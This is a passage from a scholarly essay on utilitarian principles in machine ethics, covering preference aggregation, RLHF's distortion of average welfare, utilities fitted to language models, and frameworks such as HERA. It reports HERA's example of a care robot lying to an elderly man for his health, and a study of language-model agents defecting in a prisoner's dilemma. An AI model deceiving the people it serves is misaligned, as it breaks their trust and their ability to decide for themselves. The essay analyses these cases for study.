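U(str@i) = Σᵤ P(u | str@i) × u(h)

The total to maximise is the sum of this over every structure at every time step. Rocks are included, but nearly all the probability for a rock is on its having no preferences, which gives every history the same number and so doesn't affect how histories rank.

Thermostats are harder to dismiss because they can score close to the maximum. If every utility function runs from 0 to 1, no structure can have a welfare above 1 at any time step, and a thermostat in a room that stays at 20°C has 0.99. The sum also doesn't correct for overlap between structures. Ten cells contain 1,023 different non-empty sets of cells, each with its own structure, and the total includes both a person and the same person minus a fingernail. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial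 preferences might dominate the result, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the result.

Nobody can calculate the formula's result, for several reasons. Solomonoff's prior, the measure of simplicity Oesterheld suggests for P(u), is incomputable, so no program can calculate it exactly. The sums run over infinitely many structures, goals and time steps, so the total can be infinite or depend on the order of addition. Oesterheld's partial fix is to compare two histories term by term and add up the differences. Applying the formula to our universe would also require complete information about every particle, and P(str@i | u) requires an agreed theory of rational choice, which philosophers don't have. The paper therefore offers a specification that a future machine might approximate, and Oesterheld calls it a first step.

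### Putting two people on one scale

Even with unlimited computing power, the sum would also need a rule for scaling each utility function, because the functions u and 2u describe the same preferences but 2u counts double in the total. Oesterheld says he ignores this problem, or hopes that using the same procedure for everyone is fair enough.

His formula needs a limit on the scale of utilities, though. The hypothesis "u times a googol" takes only a few more symbols to write than u, so it is only somewhat less plausible, but it counts a googol times as much. A footnote in the paper suggests restricting utilities to a range such as 0 to 1.

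The natural rule of giving everyone that range can change which option ranks first. Ada and Bram share a household robot that has one free hour. It can do the gardening, which Ada prefers, or cook, which Bram prefers. For each of them, 0 is the worst available use of the hour and 1 is the best. Ada is indifferent between gardening and a gamble with a 90% chance of her best use and a 10% chance of her worst, so gardening scores 0.9 for her. The other scores come from similar questions. The robot also asks each of them how much the gap between their best and worst uses matters to them, on a shared scale of 0 to 100 points. Ada reports 10 and Bram reports 50.

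| | Garden | Cook | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada, scaled 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | |
| Bram, scaled 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | |
| Sum of scaled utilities | 1.3 | 1.0 | Garden |
| Ada, reported points | 9 | 3 | |
| Bram, reported points | 20 | 35 | |
| Sum of reported points | 29 | 38 | Cook |

Cooking wins whenever Bram's gap is more than twice Ada's. If the scale covered only these two options, each person would give 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other, and the options would tie.

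A stranger defect of scaling from 0 to 1 is that adding an option nobody wants can change what the robot does. Suppose someone points out that the robot could also spend the hour digging up Ada's roses. Ada rates this at −20 points, and Bram finds it no worse than his existing worst option. Ada's scale now runs from −20 to 10, so gardening moves to 0.97 and cooking to 0.77. The sums become 1.37 for gardening and 1.47 for cooking, so the robot now cooks, even though neither Ada nor Bram changed their mind about gardening or cooking.

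Reported points avoid this, but people can exaggerate them. Ada could get her way by claiming that the hour matters 100 points to her. A fixed range prevents that particular exaggeration and gives everybody an equal say, which is appealing for the same reasons as voting. But a utilitarian wants equal amounts of welfare to count equally, and if Bram really has five times as much at stake, an equal say gives his welfare too little weight.

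Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons between people are easy. For example, one person's severe illness clearly outweighs another's inconvenience at wearing a mask. But they argue that each such comparison needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't supply. Even Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, the standard technical argument for adding utilities, doesn't by itself determine how much each person's utility should weigh.

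### Preferences that come apart from welfare

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people adapt their wishes to what they can get. A girl who has always heard that school is for boys may not want to go. A module that assigns a single school place based on actual preferences would give it to her brother, even if she would benefit just as much.

Counting informed preferences helps if her lack of interest rests on a mistake, such as believing that girls can't learn mathematics, but not if she knows the facts and has come to value the life she was offered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences that have adapted in this way needn't be any better informed than the earlier ones, so we can't choose between them on that basis. A hedonic module wouldn't obviously do better, because she may be content at home.

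Machines make the problem worse because they can change what people want. It may be much easier to teach a person to want what they already have than to give them what they want, and a module that scores only whether people's later wishes come true gives no extra credit for the harder method.

People also have preferences about other people's lives. Suppose two men want to marry and each would gain 0.5 from it, while 25 neighbours who disapprove would each lose 0.05. The couple's gain is 1.0 and the neighbours' loss is 1.25, so a module that counts every preference forbids the marriage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preferences that concern only one's own welfare "welfare preferences". A module that counts just those ignores the neighbours' disapproval and allows the marriage.

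This restriction seems right for the neighbours, and it also handles a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You meet an ill stranger, hope that he recovers, and never hear of him again. If he does recover, your own life does not seem to have gone better. But the restriction weakens Oesterheld's answer to the organ case. Many people who object to killing a patient for organs do so on the patient's behalf, and their objection would no longer count, leaving only the fears of people who might end up as that patient.

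### A patient who refuses

Pleasure and preference can favour different treatments for a single patient. A woman with terminal cancer refuses a stronger painkiller because it would leave her too drowsy to finish a long letter to her children. Suppose the drug would make her remaining weeks more pleasant overall, even after counting the pleasure she takes in writing.

A user of Jeremy would enter "somewhat pleasurable" for treating her and "somewhat displeasurable" for leaving her untreated, and would rate both as very likely. The preference module uses her own scale from 0 to 1.

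| | Treat | Respect the refusal | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeremy (pleasure) | 0.8 | −0.8 | Treat |
| Her actual preferences | 0.4 | 0.8 | Respect the refusal |

Most people and most hospitals would side with the preference module. But suppose she refuses because she wrongly believes that the drug will kill her within days, and would want it if she knew better. A module based on informed preferences would then recommend the drug despite her refusal, as Jeremy does. The sensible thing is to explain the facts and ask her again, but a module can recommend that only if somebody has included it in the list of actions.

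The preference module also does not give her a right to refuse. Suppose there are three children who each want her out of pain and rate treating her 0.15 above leaving her untreated. Together they contribute 0.45 in favour of treatment and her own preference contributes 0.4 against it, so the module treats her against her will. Counting only welfare preferences would fix this case too, provided the children's wish is about her rather than their own distress.

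### What human feedback measures

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They fit a reward model to these comparisons, much as Hendrycks and colleagues fitted their pleasantness scores, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This looks a lot like preference utilitarianism, since it infers utilities from choices, pools them across many people and maximises the expected result.

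However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that the labels usually record raters' judgments of how well an answer follows instructions or how harmless it is, which they call "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. A rater who marks a polite refusal as the better answer isn't reporting that her own life goes better because of it. The people the answer will affect may not be among the raters, either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule and not society's preferences.

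In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked whether RLHF would give users a high average utility if the labels did record what each user wants for themselves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses noisily with the same β. RLHF fits a single reward model to everybody's comparisons, as if they came from one "mythical user". Without a constraint that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour, this amounts to picking the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

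A small example shows what can go wrong. There are 100 users, two possible answers, and β is 5.

| | Utility of answer X | Utility of answer Y | Chance of choosing X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 users | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 75 users | 0 | 0.2 | 27% |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 | 45% |

A utilitarian picks X, but Y wins 55% of the comparisons, so RLHF picks Y. The comparisons partly reflect how strongly people care, because people who care less choose less consistently. But nobody can choose X more than 100% of the time, so once the 25 almost always choose X, a stronger preference barely changes the result.

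Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If each user gives only one comparison, any method will face cases in which the best average utility is at least about β/2 times what the method achieves. At β = 5, their exact formula gives a factor of 2.5. For large β, RLHF's worst-case factor is at least about twice this minimum, and it can be far higher once developers add the constraint on the chatbot's behaviour. A rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, essentially achieves the minimum. Brodkey and Tamez (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that this guarantee covers only the average over the whole population, not subgroups.

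These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare is lost with real chatbots. They also depend on solving the scaling problem by giving everyone the same β. That makes consistency the common unit, so someone who chooses decisively is treated as caring a lot, and a person who is just quick to make up their mind would get extra weight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should stop describing RLHF as alignment with preferences. They think it teaches a system the standards of a role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A preference utilitarian could accept such standards as a practical means, but would still want to know how well they satisfy people's preferences. Baum and Slavkovik warn that any process of collecting people's judgments only moves the moral choices to whoever decides who takes part and how to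 combine the answers.

### Preferences found in language models

Researchers have also fitted utilities to the choices of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The larger the model, the better a single utility function predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

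A utility function can be consistent without being utilitarian, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies, and those measured in language models are far from utilitarian. GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which violates the principle that everyone counts equally. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utility of N lives often fits a × ln(N) + b very well. On that curve, going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000, whereas a utilitarian who values every life equally would consider the second gain a hundred times as large.

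The method may also create some of the order it finds, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how the way models are questioned affects such results, also lets them answer "equal" or "depends". *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues mainly tested stated preferences, by asking models which of two descriptions they preferred, rather than observing what they chose when doing actual tasks.

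Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' stated preferences affect anything else. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94% of choices not used in the fitting. They had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged best. Other models compared the results without knowing which outcome had been promised.

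Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. The promised outcomes had some effect, since models did somewhat worse work when success would fund something plainly harmful. But the models' own rankings made no detectable difference, which gives little support for treating the fitted numbers as a measure of what the models want, let alone of how well anything is going for them.

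## Utility numbers that do not say what they measure

Jeremy's numbers stand for pleasure, and Oesterheld's stand for satisfied preferences. Both may have faults, but a critic knows what they should measure. Other machine-ethics systems contain a utilitarian principle that accepts any numbers the modeller enters. The principle specifies how to combine the numbers but leaves their meaning to the modeller, who does not always define it.

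### HERA

HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") is a software library that lets a robot judge one situation by several ethical principles. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, give practical reasons for using more than one principle. An action that passes several principles is likely to be acceptable to more people, and when the principles disagree, the robot can hesitate and ask a human.

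The modeller describes the situation in a causal agency model, which has six parts:

- the actions, such as throwing a switch
- the consequences, each of which either happens or doesn't
- equations that determine which consequences follow from which action
- the consequences that the agent intends by each action
- a whole number for each action and consequence, called its utility
- the options, each of which consists of performing exactly one action

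The utilitarian principle adds up the utilities of everything that holds once the agent has acted:

U(o) = Σₓ u(x)

Here o is an option, and x ranges over the consequences that happen under o and the absences of those that don't. An option is permissible if no other option has a higher total utility. In the trolley case, Lindner and colleagues set the utilities by counting deaths, with a negative number for each death and the same number, made positive, for each death avoided.

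| | One person dies | Five people die | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throw the switch | happens, −1 | doesn't happen, +5 | 4 |
| Do nothing | doesn't happen, +1 | happens, −5 | −4 |

So the switch is permissible and doing nothing is not, as one would expect from a utilitarian. But the model treats "five people die" as a single consequence and does not represent individual people, so the modellers added up the five people's losses themselves before entering −5. Another modeller might feel that any fatal accident is equally terrible, and score both consequences at −1 and both absences at +1. Then each option comes to 0 and the utilitarian principle permits both, although four more people die if nothing is done.

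Lindner and colleagues list the lack of people in their models as a limitation, because some principles depend on whether a person who is harmed also gets something in return. The lack is a more basic problem for utilitarianism, which counts everyone equally, because a model without people cannot show whether everyone is counted equally. Machine Ethics, a set of course slides from the University of Edinburgh, describes a later version of HERA that includes a principle from Kant, which considers each affected person separately. The slides still define the utilitarian principle by the highest total utility.

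HERA also treats outcomes as certain. Its equations contain only "true" and "false", so they can't represent a switch that jams one time in ten. Lindner and colleagues do allow uncertainty about values. In a puzzle called Cake or Death, a robot doesn't know whether it is right to bake three people a cake or to kill them. It has four models, in which cakes and deaths are each either good or bad, and gives each model a probability of 25%. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone punish a killing, its belief that killing is permissible on utilitarian grounds falls from 50% to 20%.

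That belief is the combined probability of the models in which killing is the best action, so it ignores the size of the utilities in each model. If three deaths, when bad, were worth −300 instead of −3, the robot would still start at 50%. A robot that averaged the utilities over the four models would rule out killing immediately.

### Scoring what doesn't happen

Lindner and colleagues also model a robot that cares for an elderly man, Mr. Smith, who won't exercise. The robot falsely tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it can't motivate him. He believes it, exercises every day and becomes healthy. They score his false belief at −1, good health at +5 and ill health at −5. Lying comes to −1 + 5 = 4 and not lying comes to −5, so the utilitarian principle permits only the lie.

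HERA's utilities are hard to interpret as measures of any one thing. They count deaths in the trolley case, mix health with truth in Mr. Smith's case, and follow people's praise in Cake or Death. A hedonist would score Mr. Smith's false belief at 0 if he never finds out, but would count his worry about the robot, which the model omits. A preference utilitarian would ask whether he minds being fooled for his own good. Lindner and colleagues instead justify the −1 on the grounds that some consequentialists think a false belief is bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* classes this as a pluralist view, on which several things besides pleasure have value. It adds that some philosophers would not call such a view utilitarian if the extra values aren't part of anyone's welfare.

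The lying case also treats absences inconsistently. Ill health, which is simply the absence of good health, has its own score, but the absence of a false belief has none. This makes no difference with the published numbers, because lying comes out better however absences are treated. But suppose a modeller thinks that deceiving Mr. Smith is much worse and changes the score for the false belief from −1 to −7.

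| Absences with a score | Lie | Don't lie | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only that of good health (HERA's pattern) | −7 + 5 = −2 | −5 | Lie |
| None | −7 + 5 = −2 | 0 | Don't lie |
| Both | −7 + 5 = −2 | 7 − 5 = 2 | Don't lie |

Every option either has a given consequence or lacks it, so only the gap between the two scores, u(c) − u(not c), affects the comparison. If good health is worth 5 and its absence 0, the gap is 5. Scoring the absence at −5 widens the gap to 10, while the gap for the false belief stays at 7, so the weight of health doubles relative to truth. This problem arises only when some absences are scored and others are not. In the trolley case, every absence has a mirror-image score, so all the gaps double and no verdict can change.

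A modeller could defend the −5 by saying that 0 stands for middling health and that the difference between good and bad health really is worth 10. On that scale, the lie should win. But HERA's format cannot distinguish a real gap of 10 from a gap of 5 that somebody entered twice. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, who define harm with similar causal models, avoid this ambiguity by stating a default utility and comparing the actual outcome with it. HERA doesn't need a default to find the best option, because a baseline shared by all options cancels out. A default would still be useful, because the modeller would have to say what zero means.

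Double counting can also happen when one consequence causes another. In HERA's boat case, an overloaded boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throws the heaviest person overboard, which saves the other three. Lindner and colleagues score only the deaths, so throwing him overboard comes to −1 + 3 = 2 and refraining comes to −1 − 3 = −4. A modeller who also gave the sinking −3, because it leads to three avoidable deaths, would count those deaths twice. HERA doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't require the modeller to mark which consequences are bad in themselves and which are bad only for what they lead to.

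### A price on the act itself

HERA lets the modeller attach a utility to an action as well as to its consequences. Lindner and colleagues suggest that someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself can move the −1 from the false belief to the act of lying. But HERA's utilitarian principle adds up only the utilities of consequences, so the −1 is then left out. The principle favours lying by 5 to −5, and would do so even if the act had a utility of −1,000.

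The number does matter to HERA's principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad effects. Among other things, the principle requires that the act itself be good or neutral and that no bad effect be the means to a good one. It forbids the lie whether the −1 is put on lying or on the false belief. Putting it on lying makes the act itself bad. Putting it on the false belief makes a bad effect the means to a good one, since the robot uses that belief to improve Mr. Smith's health.

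Leaving the act out of the utilitarian sum is correct, since consequentialism judges acts by their results alone. A module that added in −1,000 for lying would refuse to tell a lie that benefited everybody, including the person deceived. That might make it a better module, but it would not be utilitarian. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, show how much a verdict can depend on such a number. They use a trolley case with one person on each track and a principle based only on the act's own utility. Pulling the lever is permissible if its utility is 0 and forbidden if the modeller makes it negative. They conclude that a moral judgment depends on how someone conceives of the situation as well as on the principle.

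A modeller can easily get around HERA's restriction by adding a consequence called "a lie has been told", which happens whenever the robot lies. The utilitarian principle will add it up like any other consequence. Whether this still counts as consequentialism depends on whose lies the modeller includes. If anybody's lie scores −1, the robot should tell one lie to prevent two, and the module is maximising honesty in the world. If only the robot's own lie scores −1, the modeller has written a prohibition on lying in the form of an outcome.

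Some philosophers argue that any plausible moral theory can take the form of consequentialism if "consequence" is defined broadly enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the label "consequentialism" would then mean little. Hibbard's utility function for broken rules also relies on a broad definition of "consequence".

### One principle, two theories of the good

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, put the choice of values in a separate part of the program. They criticize earlier systems for coding the moral answer directly, for example by stating that a particular action is an intentional killing. In their framework, an action model determines what happens, and a causal model determines which events the agent's action causes. A theory of the good then scores those events, and a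 theory of the right uses the scores to decide what is permissible.

The score of an event is its good effects minus its bad ones. Each effect counts in proportion to the number of people involved and the importance of the value or right at stake. The modeller can also add a weight for the group those people belong to. An action's total is the sum of the scores of all its consequences. The act-utilitarian clause makes an action impermissible if another action has a higher total. The framework's rule-utilitarian clause, benefits-versus-costs test and least-bad-consequence principle also start from these scores.

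Berreby and colleagues offer two kinds of theory of the good, one based on values and the other on rights. In the first, an event is good if it displays a value such as helpfulness, bad if it displays the opposite, and neutral otherwise. In the second, an event that involves people is bad if it violates a right and good if it doesn't.

They test both on a doctor who must choose between three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. For every 100 patients, the results are:

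| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Dead | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |

On the first theory, curing is helpful, killing is harmful, and leaving someone unchanged is neither. The totals are 15 − 20 = −5 for Alpha, 30 − 25 = 5 for Beta and 50 − 30 = 20 for Gamma, so act utilitarianism permits only Gamma.

On the second, only the right to life matters. Killing violates it, so the deaths count as bad. Curing people and leaving them unchanged both involve people and don't violate the right, so both count as good. Alpha's total is 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, Beta's is 30 + 45 − 25 = 50 and Gamma's is 50 + 20 − 30 = 40. Act utilitarianism now permits only Alpha, although the act-utilitarian clause is unchanged.

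The second theory is a version of what Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", on which we should minimise rights violations. A utilitarian of rights would violate one person's right if doing so prevented two similar violations. Nozick rejected this view because he thought rights limit what we may do to each person and aren't a quantity to maximise.

Another problem with Berreby and colleagues' version is that it awards points for rights that nobody violates, just as HERA scores absences. With a fixed 100 patients, the treatment with the fewest deaths still scores highest, because the total is always 100 minus twice the number of deaths. But if the doctor gives Alpha to 1,000 patients instead of 100, the total rises from 60 to 600 while deaths rise from 20 to 200. A doctor who stays at home and causes no events scores 0, which is lower than either total. Counting only the violations,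 at −1 each, would still rank Alpha above Beta and Gamma, but staying at home would score higher than all three.

Neither theory takes into account how well the patients' lives go. A utilitarian who does has to know how good life with the disease is. Suppose death counts as 0, a healthy life as 1 and life with the disease as w. Then the totals are 15 + 65w for Alpha, 30 + 45w for Beta and 50 + 20w for Gamma.

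| Basis of the score | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | −5 | 5 | 20 | Gamma |
| Right to life | 60 | 50 | 40 | Alpha |
| Welfare, w = 0.5 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 60 | Gamma |
| Welfare, w = 0.9 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 68 | Alpha |

Gamma is best if w is below about 0.78, Alpha is best if w is higher, and Beta is never best. The helpfulness theory ranks the treatments exactly as a welfare score with w = 0.5 would, because it puts an unchanged patient halfway between a dead one and a cured one. The right-to-life theory matches w = 1, as if the disease did no harm. Each theory therefore implies a value for life with the disease, which is the first thing a utilitarian would ask about, but nobody chose either value by thinking about what it is like to have the disease. The only evidence in the case is the word "harrowing", which suggests a low w and so makes Gamma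 the likelier utilitarian choice.

None of these scores reflects the fact that thirty of Gamma's fifty cures depend on organs from the thirty patients it kills. The framework's version of the doctrine of double effect forbids Gamma for this reason on both theories of the good. A plain utilitarian sum does not count this against Gamma unless it includes the loss of trust in hospitals.

### Ranking outcomes without numbers

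*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) uses no utility numbers. Its framework describes an outcome as a list of facts, such as "five people are alive" or "the drone is destroyed", and sorts the facts into positive and negative. The modeller says which facts are preferable to which. A decision is acceptable on utilitarian grounds if its positive facts are preferable to the alternative's positive facts and its negative facts to the alternative's negative facts. If, in either comparison, neither set of facts is preferable to the other, the judgment is "undetermined".

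In the footbridge case this gives the usual answer that pushing is acceptable, because five people alive is preferable to one person alive and one death is preferable to five. To compare longer lists, Bonnemains and colleagues suggest two rules. The first requires every fact on the better list to beat at least one fact on the worse list. The second requires every fact on the worse list to be beaten by at least one fact on the better list. They show that the choice of rule can change the result. If "the agent has not become a murderer" is added to the good facts for not pushing, and five lives don't beat it, then saving the five is better than not pushing under the first rule but not under the second.

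Neither rule adds anything up, which is a serious problem for a framework labelled utilitarian. Suppose a rescue boat can save either ten people on one roof or four families of three on four other roofs. The modeller enters the ten people as one fact and each family as a separate fact. Ten people alive is preferable to three people alive, and three deaths are preferable to ten. The ten are therefore preferred to each family, and under both rules the boat should save the ten and let the other twelve drown. If the modeller had entered the four families as a single fact, the boat would save the twelve, but a utilitarian verdict can't depend on how people are grouped into facts.

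Bonnemains and colleagues also want to compare things as different as human lives and military equipment. In their main example, a drone can block a missile that is about to hit a supply shed near civilians and be destroyed, or it can go on to destroy the missile launcher, which threatens an ammunition factory. Without a ranking of people and goods, the utilitarian judgment is undetermined. If the modeller ranks people above goods, the drone must block the missile. The authors concede that this ranking ignores magnitude, so a slight injury to one civilian would outweigh the loss of the whole factory. For a utilitarian, a factory matters only because of what its loss would do to people, which could be much worse than a slight injury.

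Bonnemains and colleagues assume that all the facts are certain, as HERA does, and acknowledge that their models rest on their own interpretation of each theory. Their use of the word "utilitarian" is the loosest of the three frameworks, since HERA and Berreby and colleagues at least add up utilities.

### Does it help that the assumptions are visible?

The designers of these systems commonly defend them by arguing that nobody agrees on what is good, so a program should keep its definition of good separate, where people can see and replace it. Lindner and colleagues state openly that their utilitarian principle presupposes some theory of what is good. Berreby and colleagues argue that replacing one part while holding the rest constant shows what that part contributes. Bonnemains and colleagues similarly argue that formal models in general help to locate subjectivity, though they don't remove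 it.

The medical case is a good demonstration because a single replacement changes the verdict, and everyone can see which one. A reader can also work out from the published clauses, in only a few minutes, that an uncured patient counts as a complete success under the right-to-life theory. Nobody could find such a mistake by reading a reward model trained on thousands of human ratings.

But seeing a number doesn't tell readers what assumption is behind it. Anyone who opens HERA's lying model can see that ill health scores −5, but not whether somebody chose that score after considering Mr. Smith's welfare or simply to mirror the +5. The defence works better for Berreby and colleagues, whose theories of the good at least have names and rules.

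Even people who understand every number may not foresee the result of applying a principle to them. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home they modelled in Juno, their reimplementation of HERA. There is a fire at night, and the house can turn on the lights, start an evacuation, do both or do neither. People can leave only if they can see. Dennis and Fisher gave "people are safe" a utility of 10 and "lights are on" a utility of −1, because lighting uses electricity.

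HERA's utilitarian principle selects evacuating the house with the lights on, which has a total utility of 9, while every other option has 0 or less. Dennis and Fisher instead used the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The house did not evacuate because the lights counted as slightly bad and people needed them to escape.

Neither number was a typing error, and a customer would probably have approved both. Dennis and Fisher therefore reject the idea that an explicit ethical system is correct as long as the people it affects have approved its values. The case also shows that the parts are less interchangeable than the modular defence implies, because anyone who replaces the principle has to check the numbers again. A −1 for electricity is almost irrelevant under a principle that adds the numbers, but decisive under one that depends only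 on whether a number is negative.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, objects that a human has to build HERA's causal models in advance and that the robot can't revise them when its circumstances change. Lindner and colleagues agree this is a limitation and hope robots will one day learn the models from observation or conversation. Berreby and colleagues say they want to move the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. Their program takes over tracing consequences and adding up scores, but a person still decided that a cure displays helpfulness and that an uncured patient displays nothing.

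Dennis and Fisher recommend testing a system on situations where the right answer is clear, such as checking that the house evacuates in every fire, day or night. For a utilitarian module, one such test would be to check anonymity by swapping two people's welfare. Running this test in HERA would require a separate consequence for each person's welfare, which its format already allows.

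## Judging acts or judging rules

HERA scores each available option separately, as most utilitarian modules do. A rule-utilitarian module would take five steps to score codes (sets of rules that a whole population might adopt) and judge each act by the best one.

1. List the candidate codes. One might say "keep your promises", and another "keep your promises unless breaking one does more good".
2. Choose a level of acceptance, meaning the share of the population that accepts the code.
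3. Forecast the consequences at that level. They include the cost of teaching the code and the effects of people knowing that others accept it.
4. Choose the code with the best forecast.
5. Check the act against that code. If the code allows the act, it is right, even if some other act would have done more good.

The value of a code c is then:

V(c) = Σₛ p(s | share q accepts c) × [w₁(s) + … + wₙ(s)]

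Here q is the level of acceptance, and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for single acts. In that formula, p(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if one machine does a and everybody else behaves as they actually do. A forecast for a code instead describes a world in which most people may behave differently.

Philosophers have filled in these steps in different ways. Richard Brandt, who introduced the names "act utilitarianism" and "rule utilitarianism" in 1959, wanted codes that a society could really teach, so the rules must be few and simple enough for ordinary people to learn. Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), supposes that the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepts the code, and suggests 90% as a working figure. (He also gives some priority to the worst off, so his theory is not purely utilitarian.)

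Hooker assumes less than 100% acceptance because a code needs rules for dealing with people who reject it. Bench-Capon adapts the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer each agent can work or play, and those who play have no food in winter. A worker has a surplus, and can either feast on it or use it to save a player from starving. Judged as a single act, sharing is clearly better, because a life matters more than a feast. But if workers always feed the idle, agents have little reason to work, and they will all starve if nobody does.

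Bench-Capon therefore suggests that a rule utilitarian could support refusing food as a punishment. He admits the penalty is draconian and considers forgiving a first or second offence. If a module assumed that everyone accepts the rule "work in summer", this question would not arise, because there would be no idlers to feed or punish.

### What general expectations add

Suppose a hundred agents have each made a promise. If one agent breaks its promise while the others keep theirs, it gains 2 and nobody else loses anything. Confidence in promises is worth 10 to each agent, and it disappears if they all break theirs.

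| What the other 99 do | Effect of one more broken promise | Better act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All keep | +2 | Break |
| 50 break, 49 keep | +2 | Break |
| All break | 2 − 1,000 = −998 | Keep |

An act-utilitarian module that expects the others to keep their promises will therefore break its own. If all hundred agents reason this way, they gain 100 × 2 = 200 and lose 100 × 10 = 1,000, so the code "break your promise when you gain 2 by it" is worth −800, compared with 0 for "keep your promise".

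Each agent calculated correctly but wrongly expected the others to keep their promises. In *Rule Utilitarianism and Decision Theory* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi traces such failures to what each agent treats as fixed. An act utilitarian takes everyone else's behaviour as given and looks for the best response, while a rule utilitarian chooses one strategy for all rule utilitarians at once. The same difference matters in elections, where a good proposal can fail because each supporter correctly thinks one vote is unlikely to decide the result and so doesn't vote.

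Act and rule utilitarianism disagree in the promise case only because confidence disappears all at once. If each broken promise instead reduced everybody's confidence by 0.1, breaking one would lose 0.1 × 100 = 10 and gain 2, so the act-utilitarian module would keep its promise too. Much everyday promise-keeping is probably like this, and an act utilitarian can explain it without judging any codes.

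Expectations can also do harm before anyone breaks a promise, since few people would lend money to someone who openly repays debts only when repaying does the most good. Harsanyi considers its effects on expectations one of rule utilitarianism's main advantages. A single secret act doesn't affect what people expect, but a generally accepted code does, because it is hard to keep secret.

### Does the best code just copy act utilitarianism?

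The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected in 1956 that a utilitarian has no good reason to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. He called following the rule anyway "rule worship". If the rule utilitarian keeps adding exceptions for such cases, the best set of rules ends up as "do whatever has the best consequences", which is act utilitarianism. David Lyons made the argument more precise in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), arguing that if we describe acts in full, including what other people are doing at the time, some versions of rule utilitarianism give exactly the same verdicts as act utilitarianism.

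In the promise case, "keep your promise" beats "break your promise", but neither is the best code on the numbers given. Under "break your promise unless everybody else is breaking theirs", 99 agents would break their promises and one would keep its promise, which would be enough to preserve confidence, for a total of +198.

Rule utilitarians such as Brandt and Hooker answer that a code has to be judged by what would happen if real people accepted it, and not by what would happen if they followed it perfectly. This brings in three costs:

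- Learning: a code with thousands of exceptions takes a long time to teach, and most people would never master it.
- Trust: if people know that 99 agents in 100 will break their promises, confidence may disappear anyway. The total is then 198 − 1,000 = −802, slightly worse than if everyone broke their promises.
- Error: people who are free to make exceptions will make them in their own favour, or misjudge what everybody else is doing.

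An act utilitarian can accept all this and still use simple rules as everyday guides, as Hare recommended. For a rule utilitarian, the best set of rules determines whether an act is right.

### Machines that share one program

The costs are large for human beings, but they could be quite different for a hundred machines that run the same program.

Teaching machines a complicated rule takes almost no extra effort, since a program with ten thousand exceptions is as easy to copy as one with ten. The designer still has to think of the exceptions, and Bench-Capon considers it impossible to foresee them all. Copying also doesn't guarantee that a machine will act on its instructions. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) had language-model agents play two kinds of game under moral framings such as privacy protection and contractual reporting. All the models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma,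 where a player can gain by betraying a partner, than in a game about contributing to a shared pot. A forecast of how a rule would work in machines therefore also needs a realistic estimate of how often they will comply.

Errors become more dangerous, because identical machines make the same ones. Suppose the best code is "keep your promise", but each agent has a 5% chance of wrongly breaking it. Among a hundred people who err independently, about five break their promises and people still trust promises. A hundred identical machines in identical situations either all keep their promises or all break them, so there is a 5% chance of losing 800, an average loss of 40. This favours simple rules that engineers can test. A designer could also remove the forbidden act from the machine's options, but Bench-Capon objects that such a machine could not break the rule even when it should.

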